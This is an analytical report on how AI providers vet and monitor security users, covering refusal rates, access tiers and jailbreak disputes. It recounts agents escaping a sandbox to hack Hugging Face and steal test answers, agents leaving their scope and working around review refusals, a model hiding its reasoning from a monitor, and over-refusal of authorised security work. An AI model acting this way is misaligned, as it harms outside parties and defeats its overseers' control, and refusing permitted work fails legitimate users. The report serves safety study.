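A filter that reads only the conversation has no access to the agreement that makes a penetration test legal. The target's address can also be misleading. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) set up deliberately flawed practice websites on a local machine but made them appear under the addresses of real ones. Security teams sometimes do this to make a test realistic. Attacking the practice sites could not hurt anyone, yet six of the eight models refused 70% to 100% of the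 tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, citing American computer crime law and the real website's ownership of the address.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13%, but Jones and colleagues attribute this to a general willingness to attack rather than better judgement about the target. They propose that AI agents inspect a site before deciding, for instance by checking its security certificate. That would prevent this mistake, but correctly identifying a hospital's server does not show whether the hospital has hired the person asking.

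Both legitimate users and attackers can say they have permission. In Campbell and colleagues' data, requests that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused more often than requests without one, at 21.8% compared with 11.6%. Requests that combined such a statement with offensive vocabulary were refused most often, at 50%.

Part of the gap may exist because students claimed authorisation mainly when a request sounded bad. The researchers reworded refused requests to remove these claims, and the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is good evidence that the claims themselves caused some refusals, although a few of the refused requests might have succeeded unchanged because models' answers vary between attempts.

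Distrusting such claims is not necessarily irrational. Suppose that one security request in 1,000 is harmful, and that attackers claim authorisation in half of their requests while honest users do so in a tenth of theirs. Among requests with a claim, the harmful share is then

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.5%.

Requests that include the claim are five times as likely as average to be malicious, but 199 out of 200 people who make it are still honest. A filter that learns this pattern and blocks all of these requests will therefore block almost entirely honest people, even though the pattern is real.

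Evidence of permission is more useful when it comes from a source that the user cannot edit. *SudoBench* (2026) tests AI agents whose surrounding software gives them a machine-readable record of whether a request is authenticated and which permissions it has. The researchers sampled 500 cases in which agents from ten models correctly refused, and used another AI model to judge why. In 71.8% of cases the agent cited the missing authorisation, in 10% it refused or failed for an unrelated reason, and the rest were unclear. The sample contains only correct refusals, so it shows that agents can act on such a record, but not how reliably they do.

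A provider could attach a similar record to each account and let its classifiers use it alongside the text. The record would be only as trustworthy as the checks behind it. Recording who the user is would also be easier than recording which targets they may test, because a provider can confirm once that somebody works for a security firm, but that person's permission changes with every client.

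## How users qualify for wider access

An attacker can claim to be a security tester as easily as a real tester can. In September 2025, before either company had launched its current access programmes, Anthropic caught a group posing as security testers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

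The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attacks into small technical tasks that looked ordinary on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The sustained activity eventually exposed the operators, and Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banning their accounts.

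The false story was easy to make up, and Claude had no way to check it. Access programmes ask for evidence that takes more time or money to fake, such as a government ID, a registered company or a public record of reported flaws.

### How the programmes developed

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. By April, Axios was reporting a broader shift at OpenAI, from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In August the company introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general-purpose models with fewer safeguards and Daybreak Red for specialised cyber models.

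Anthropic ran two separate access programmes for about six months. Project Glasswing, which began in April, gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model. An early version of the Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. A capable team outside Glasswing therefore had no direct access to Mythos.

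In October Anthropic combined the two programmes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. At OpenAI, by contrast, a user's tier determines which models they can access.

### The current rules

The table combines the December version of Anthropic's guide with OpenAI's August announcement of its tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Evidence | User limit | Target review time |
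|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of the work | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations | As above, plus proof of a testing team or a firm's record, and stricter security controls | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
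| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | As above, plus proof of permission to test such systems and an account of what Red Team Access blocks | 25 | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, legal attestations | Not stated | Not stated |
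| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised vulnerability research, exploit development, red teaming | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, legal attestations, separate approval for the specialised models | Not stated | Not stated |

In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion and the other activities named earlier, as well as physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

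When OpenAI launched its programme, it prohibited even trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised tests. The ban on malware is hard to apply to red teams, which often write hidden remote-control programs much like the ones criminals use. The rules OpenAI published in June rely more on purpose and permission, treating a dual-use activity as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it.

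Customers admitted to Daybreak Red do not automatically get the newest model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a select group of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI also created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. Under the June rules, no contract or purchase could guarantee access to the specialised model of the time.

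There is less public evidence of comparable programmes at other companies. According to Riley, Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model when it launched in September. That head start is not the same as a permanent set of tiers with published rules. Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, but customers of those services who want wider access have to apply to Anthropic.

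### Three applicants

If a bug hunter works alone and lives on rewards for reported flaws, Anthropic would consider her only for Defense Access. She must describe her work and have a paid plan, a government photo ID, and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes the eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's guide does not list such a record as a requirement for individuals, but a public profile on a bug bounty site would help document her work.

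Defense Access covers her independent bounty research and lets her validate flaws. In the invented picture library, she could probably use the model to make the file that causes the crash. Turning the crash into control of the program is exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. Without it, she could earn less, because some bounty programmes pay more for a working exploit.

OpenAI accepts applications from individuals for both of its tiers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants must pass a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks similar to those banks carry out. The Blue tier might be enough for an individual, since it allows most proof-of-concept work.

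Anthropic's rules may also leave her another route to exploit development. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single recent credit in the firm's name in the public register of flaws. If she set up a company and reported her next flaw through it, she would appear to have the necessary evidence. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed criteria does not guarantee approval. She would also need an organisation's account and security controls that include background checks, and it is unclear how a one-person company would meet the background-check requirement.

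Now take a penetration testing firm that has five employees and has been in business for two years. It has no accreditation and no credited flaws. It can still qualify for Red Team Access if it provides all of the following:

- a business registration that is at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

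If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits for a decision.

By default, every tier covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, so Red Team Access alone would not let the firm use Claude for its clients. Client work needs a second approval, usually as a managed service, in which the firm's staff run the model and review everything before the client receives it. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, and may remove a firm that starts serving clients without approval.

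The registration rule would exclude a six-month-old firm founded by experienced testers, unless it had stronger proof such as an accreditation or credit for finding a flaw. Such credit is fairly easy to earn for firms that look for flaws in widely sold products, but much harder for firms that test clients' private systems, because the public register of flaws mostly covers widely used products.

OpenAI's June rules, which predate Blue and Red, are ambiguous for a firm like this. They allow work on systems that the user has explicit permission to test, but they limit access to internal use and prohibit customer-facing work. The rules most naturally mean that the testers could use the model on a client's network but could not let the client use it. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI also started a partner programme that month that lets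 security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in what they sell.

The third applicant is the red team of a company that runs a power grid. Anthropic says Defense Access, rather than Specialized Access, suits most operators of critical infrastructure. To attack the company's own office network, the team would need Red Team Access. It would have to prove that the company has a security programme, and a legal security obligation in the energy sector is enough to prove this. It would also have to provide the company's listing in the sector's registry, and give its leader's name and its approximate size. Finally, it would have to show its skills through certificates, published work or a redacted report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

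Testing the equipment that controls the grid requires Specialized Access. The team would have to show that it is authorised to test such systems and list the activities that Red Team Access does not allow. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. If the team were approved, the ban on physical damage would still apply. The team could presumably use the model to find out whether an intruder could reach a transformer's controls, but not to damage the transformer.

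If the grid company uses outside testers, the testing firm has to apply instead. A small utility might then have to find a firm that has passed both the Specialized review and the separate review for client work.

### What the checks prove

A photo ID and a live selfie show that the applicant is probably the person named on the ID, and a business registration shows that a company exists. Certificates and credit for finding security flaws show skill, which attackers need too. A long public record is somewhat better evidence of honesty, because the applicant has a reputation to lose, but it cannot show how the applicant will act in the future.

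The checks provide even less evidence that applicants have permission for their tests. A small firm's redacted contract shows only that it once had a client. An in-house team that confirms somebody approves each test is only promising to follow a procedure. None of the evidence on Anthropic's list identifies the systems an applicant will test in future.

OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and has them sign legal attestations. Someone who has given a real name and signed a false statement is easier to punish than an anonymous user with a cover story. This deters people whom the authorities can reach, but has little effect on someone working for a foreign government.

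Similar checks in 2025 would have made the espionage campaign harder, because its operators would have needed a verifiable company. But a state can register a company, wait a year and hire certified testers. It can also break into a firm that already has access, which is one reason both providers impose security requirements on approved users.

More checks may not help much if the most capable attackers can pass all of them. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 9,900 are honest, 90 are ordinary criminals and ten work for states. Two independent checks each stop 90% of the criminals but nobody else.

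| | Honest | Criminals | State-backed | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,900 | 90 | 10 | 1% |
| After the first check | 9,900 | 9 | 10 | 0.19% |
| After the second check | 9,900 | about 1 | 10 | 0.11% |

In the earlier example, providing exploits was worthwhile only if the malicious share was below 0.1%. The two checks together leave it slightly above that level, and a third check of the same kind would hardly reduce it because nearly all the remaining attackers work for states. These attackers are also likely to do the most damage. The provider would need a different kind of evidence to identify them, such as intelligence about front companies, or would have to catch them by monitoring their use.

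### Results instead of access

Some defenders can benefit from a strong model without qualifying to use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model, because an attacker can try to steer it. A customer who only receives a patch or a security alert has much less chance to do that. Anthropic therefore began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products. A hospital could buy such a product and get the patches without applying to Anthropic for access.

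Anthropic now accepts applications for products of this kind if the product is for defensive work, its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, and data retention is on. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

This approach is safest for patches and alerts. A report on an unpatched flaw can help an attacker who never uses the model, so a scanning service also has to know whose code it is scanning. That is easier when the maintainers sign up themselves. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

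The disadvantage for defenders is that they can get only the results a product was built to give. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar program on a hospital server may need to ask the model questions that no vendor anticipated.

### Small maintainers

The current rules partly address O'Shei's complaint that vetted access favours large companies. An open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual, without a company or a certificate, and pays only for an ordinary plan and any extra usage.

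Both providers also offer funding, mostly as credits for their own models. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund has $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment for subsidised access, training and technical support in the United States and abroad. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes it as a six-month commitment and invites community banks, nonprofits, local governments, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers to register their interest.

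Registering interest does not guarantee support, and credits do not compensate volunteers for the time they spend checking a model's reports. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI built with the security firm Trail of Bits, does more to help by having experts check the findings and test the patches, while maintainers decide what to accept. Anthropic has a programme for critical infrastructure that provides on-site engineers as well as models. Such help is probably worth more to a small water utility than an approved account, but the number of people who can provide it is limited.

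### Defenders outside the United States

More foreign public bodies have gained access since Chatham House counted only a few. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had joined Project Glasswing. Axios reports that OpenAI has partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. Anthropic said in June that it intended to include overseas organisations in future expansions of Glasswing.

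OpenAI's list contains only wealthy US allies, and no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Organisations elsewhere may still apply, but their location can count against them. *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, by the security-key maker Yubico, reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Anthropic said in its October guide that it considered an applicant's legal environment and the risks that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel access.

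These rules address a real problem, because a local security firm's honesty offers little protection if its government can order it to hand over its account. But the rules also penalise hospitals for the conduct of their governments. Hospitals in these countries run much of the same software as hospitals elsewhere, so patches for widely used products still protect them. Flaws in software used only in their own country are likely to go unrepaired for longer, unless local teams can find them with other models. Products that deliver only results could also help, because they leave less for a government to seize.

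### Who decides

OpenAI has said that admission should depend on objective checks, but its June rules leave room for judgement. It considers the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A school's only IT technician would find that ability harder to show than a browser maker would, even if both passed the same identity check.

Anthropic publishes more of its criteria, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. However, it can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The guide does not mention any appeal outside the company. A mistaken withdrawal could be very expensive for a testing firm whose contracts depend on the model.

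The October guide also explained why Anthropic might turn an organisation down. Besides location, the reasons included a main business outside defence, an identity that Anthropic could not confirm, and customers who were mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. The December version omits this explanation. Publishing the reasons helps dishonest applicants prepare, although a foreign intelligence service would probably have expected such general factors, and it also lets honest applicants see whether they have any chance.

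The US government's part in Specialized Access is the hardest to judge. Intelligence agencies may recognise a front company even if it has all the right certificates, and they know a good deal about who runs the country's power and payment systems. A mistake at this level could be disastrous, so an AI company has good reason not to decide alone who gets access.

For a European grid operator, though, the same review gives a foreign government a say in whether the operator may use a tool to test its own equipment. That government also conducts cyber operations. The application must describe the tests the operator wants to run, which could hint at where it expects to find weaknesses, and Anthropic's guide does not specify how much of this the government sees. The operator's access would also depend on American policy, which had already forced Anthropic to suspend models in June.

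Organisations that joined Glasswing early move into Specialized Access without a new review for the current models, while newcomers face a review with no target date. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

An independent body could reduce the conflict of interest. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it suggested that such a body, with members from the public and private sectors, might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. If that body also handled admissions, an applicant could qualify once for several companies' models and appeal to someone who neither sells the model nor works for a single government. To vet applicants well, the body would need intelligence from several countries, which would have to agree on whom to trust.

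## What is checked after access is granted

A provider vets an applicant once, but the approved account may stay open for years. In that time, a thief could take it over, an employee could misuse it, or its owner could sell access to outsiders. Approved users also give long tasks to AI agents, models that run commands and use software tools by themselves. An agent may attack a system without authorisation.

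| Risk | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | A criminal lures a tester to a fake login page | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived credentials, limits on devices and networks |
| Dishonest insider | An employee uses the company's access to attack a former employer | Background checks, limits on the number of users, monitoring |
| Resale | A testing firm lets paying customers send requests to the model | Limit to internal use, separate approval for client work, monitoring |
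| Agent that exceeds its scope | An agent breaks into another company's server to finish its task | Sandbox, written scope, review of actions before they run |

### Stolen accounts

Multi-factor login usually requires a password and a second proof, such as a code from a phone. A fake login page can collect both and pass them to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key blocks this attack because its reply works only for the web address that requested it, so a reply given to the fake page is useless on the real site. Security specialists call login methods with this protection phishing-resistant.

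OpenAI has required hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. Individuals who do not turn on the Advanced Account Security setting get Astra with standard access instead of Daybreak Blue. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login for Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Defense Access accepts ordinary multi-factor login until 15 December 2026.

Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Developers sometimes publish these keys by accident, for example in shared code. Until the December deadline, organisations with Defense Access must replace their keys at least every seven days. A key that leaks at a random point in that week keeps working for three and a half days on average. That is plenty of time for an attacker with a strong model, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest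 range took less than six hours.

After the deadline, Defense Access will not allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the cloud platform running a customer's program confirms the program's identity, and the program receives a short-lived credential. Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about the higher tiers. Its application checklist includes weekly key replacement, while its setup instructions require administrators to turn keys off.

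A secure login does not stop malware on the tester's computer from taking over after the tester logs in. Anthropic therefore requires red teams to use devices that their organisation controls and to restrict outgoing network connections. Specialized Access also requires malware protection on those devices. Riley reports that API requests for GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks by default, so someone with stolen credentials would also have to get into one of those networks.

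### Dishonest insiders

These measures do little against an employee who misuses a legitimate account. Background checks may catch people with a record of dishonesty, but not someone who turns dishonest later. Limiting the number of users lowers this risk. Suppose one approved user in 1,000 would misuse the model, independently of the others. A team of 25, the limit for Specialized Access, would then have a 2.5% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.999²⁵). At Red Team Access's limit of 75, the chance would be 7.2%, and in a group of 1,000 it would be 63%.

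Anthropic counts every administrator towards an organisation's user limit. An organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it has few enough users again. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application.

Defense Access has no default limit for organisations, which is easier to justify because the work it permits is less dangerous. But on Anthropic's Team plan, access goes to every user, including those who do no security work. Larger customers can assign it by role or workspace, and Anthropic advises them to give each group only the tier it needs.

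### Why monitoring needs stored data

If an insider or a thief misuses an approved account, the provider has to detect it from the account's activity. A single request may reveal little. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign split their attacks into small technical tasks, and OpenAI expects attackers to spread individually permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and products. Investigators can connect those steps only if someone has kept records of them.

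Many business customers want the opposite, zero data retention, under which a provider does not store their requests and the answers after processing them. Security teams have good reasons to ask for this, since their conversations may describe unpatched flaws, and a provider that stored such conversations from thousands of teams would be an attractive target.

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider cannot reread earlier conversations after a suspicious request or have a person check whether an automated flag was a false alarm. Human review matters most for approved users, because an approved red team routinely makes exploit requests that would be suspicious coming from the public. A reviewer has to look for other signs, such as a target that does not fit the team's stated work.

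Anthropic therefore requires data retention and human review of automated safety flags by default. But organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero data retention, as long as the work is internal. With these customers, Anthropic has to rely more on its original vetting and on blocking requests in real time.

Anthropic is also preparing an option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This could satisfy a bank that does not want its security records on another company's servers. How well it guards against a dishonest customer will depend on whether the customer can delete or alter the records before anyone reviews them.

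Few customers can use the programme through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because the programme requires human review of safety flags and Bedrock does not yet support it. For now, of the Bedrock customers, Anthropic admits only those with a retention exemption. It plans to let others apply through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards once that option is available, and says it is working on wider access in the meantime.

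OpenAI also monitors trusted users. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, the company may review it more closely, first automatically and then, in some cases, by hand. It can then add monitoring, block more types of request, restrict the account's access to cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. Some of these steps are mild enough to use on a suspicion that may be wrong.

### Rules for firms that serve clients

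Anthropic vets the testing firm but not the firm's customers. If those customers could prompt the model, an attacker could get around the vetting by hiring an approved firm. Approval therefore covers only internal use by default, and firms need a second approval for client work.

In a managed service, clients cannot prompt the model themselves, and the firm's staff review all work before clients receive it. For example, a penetration tester could use the model to break into a client's website, then give the client a report that describes the weaknesses but omits working attack code the client does not need.

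A firm must apply separately for each service and explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Without approval, a firm can still use the model on its own systems, but it must keep customers' traffic in a separate workspace. Team plans cannot separate customsers' traffic from the firm's own, so a firm on one may not serve customers from that account until Anthropic approves the service.

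Anthropic may find it hard to detect a firm that serves clients without approval, because a tester who secretly passes on a stranger's requests looks much like a tester with many projects. Unusual working hours or a sudden change in targets could reveal such a firm, but an honest firm that wins a large contract might show the same signs.

Companies that serve many users through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each user to that user's requests. If a company labels its users honestly, OpenAI can act against one abusive user without cutting off the others.

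### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later published a technical report.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working exploits, to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet connection, but they could download software packages through an internal service.

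The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems together with login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran code on the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained test solutions from a database.

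OpenAI's technical report traces this partly to tasks that may have been impossible. The evaluation included tasks that no model had ever solved, which made up 22% of all its tasks but 93% of those agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to use the board. Earlier training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding models that got around a restriction to complete a task.

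OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents got out through a different flaw the next day. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved.

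OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity, and that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but they rely on reconstructions OpenAI made when it already knew what to look for. The June alert also shows that detecting a problem is not enough if staff let the work continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

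The comparison with public products is less reassuring for approved users because their models run with fewer safeguards, so these users depend more on their own precautions.

### Sandboxes, written scope and review

OpenAI's main recommendations to Daybreak customers are to run agents in a sandbox without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and have a second model review risky actions before the agent takes them. A customer testing a hospital's booking website might write a scope that includes the website but excludes patient records, and use a sandbox that can connect only to a copy of the site.

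A sandbox can fail through an ordinary mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, while testing OpenAI's models, told agents they had no internet access when a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

A written scope can also leave gaps. In July, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and told them which simulated networks they could attack. It did not say how they were allowed to use the rest of the internet. AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI considers the missing instructions a possible cause.

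AISI then tested the effect of clearer instructions. It gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the scope did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the intended boundary in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some of these runs, it invented identities and tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When AISI stated more explicitly that internet access was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the boundary in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

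Adding one restriction reduced the rate thirtyfold, so a customer can benefit greatly from the small effort of writing a precise scope. But a customer cannot foresee every shortcut an agent might find, and the two remaining cases violated an explicit ban. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when it had identified them as automated in its reasoning.

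Review before execution is meant to catch actions that the scope and the sandbox don't prevent. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a feature called auto-review uses a second model to check commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the second model rejects a command, the agent is instructed not to try anything similar. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs it tested. The company strongly encourages Daybreak customers to switch from full-access mode to auto-review but does not require it.

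To test whether an agent would look for a way around a rejection, OpenAI started each run just after auto-review had refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was instead a warning or an access error in the software the agent was using, Astra tried to work around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Most of those situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards.

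OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while Astra uses tools for customers, and can pause or end a conversation. The monitoring system runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step beforehand, so harm can occur before the system intervenes. When an API customer's requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, the system cannot connect them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

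Reading the agent's reasoning cannot reliably replace checking its actions. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a forbidden service and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some of its successful attacks. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every successful attack.

OpenAI applies stricter controls to its own work on Astra than it asks of customers. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of all agentic use of the model. OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet these requirements. A small security firm would struggle to meet them, although it may run a model with almost the same abilities.

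### Testing whether GPT-6 Cyber stays in scope

OpenAI presents GPT-6 Cyber as a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The main published evidence comes from ExploitGym Honeypot, a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI selected some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby service outside the assignment. Breaking into that service takes effort but is much easier than solving the assigned problem, so a stuck agent has a tempting way to cheat.

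Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, the observed rate fell to zero.

In OpenAI's earlier tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden services in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. These figures may not be directly comparable with the newer ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a copy of Sol with extra training, so the large gap between the two models' results could come from that training, different test settings or both.

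A rate of 0.07% is very low for one run, but companies may run agents thousands of times. If each run carried that risk independently, 1,000 runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰). Most real tasks are less frustrating than the test tasks, which should lower the risk, but a real company network has many more things to attack than the two services OpenAI planted. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect result on this test does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real work.

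Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. During the Honeypot problems, Astra often considered whether its task was intentionally impossible, and a model that suspects a trap may be more careful than it would be on a customer's network. In AISI's simulation, the same suspicion could have made Astra less careful, because attacking a fake system hurts nobody. AISI is still investigating this, but notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

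## Whether the refusals can be bypassed

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Someone who finds a good one for a public model needs no ID check, employer or approved account, so access tiers are only useful if jailbreaks are hard to find or unlock little. Anthropic's strongest models went offline in June 2026 for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about how much one jailbreak mattered.

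### The suspension of Fable 5

In the month before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

The US government then learned of the report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards to find software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June it applied export controls to both models. The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

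On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations which, according to GovCon Wire, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic maintains that the bypass was close to harmless. In its tests, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocks as a precaution.

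That comparison is good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about the technique. An attacker who could get past the classifiers would next try the technique on software in which only Fable 5 can find flaws. Anthropic states that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its account does not describe any attempt to expose such capabilities with it.

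Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on the new classifier, which stops the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but Anthropic says it would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Fable 5 already blocked many harmless requests by mistake, and the classifier blocks more of them. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes IBM's head of offensive research, Valentina Palmiotti, who complained at launch that the model rejected tasks as innocent as reading a blog post.

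The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports this as CAISI's description of the new safeguards, but the wording is Anthropic's and covers the old ones too. If Anthropic's summary is fair, CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the suspension.

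The government said less in public about how dangerous the bypass was. Fortune (2026) reports that the government cited security concerns when it imposed the controls. When it lifted them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which does not explain why they approved it.

A short pause was defensible because, three days after the launch, officials knew that somebody had bypassed the safeguards and could not yet know what else the technique would get the model to do. But export controls were poorly suited to the problem. They did not bar American attackers, and foreign attackers could still use Kimi K2.7. They also cut off foreign defenders whom Anthropic had vetted for Mythos 5 and who did not need a jailbreak.

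Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the main lesson is that the US government has no set process for approving the most advanced models. Anthropic wants a transparent process, with legal rules that apply equally to all leading developers. In the meantime, it has promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to support government testers, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

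### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another disputed report besides Amazon's. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle while people use "jailbreak" for both trivial and disastrous bypasses.

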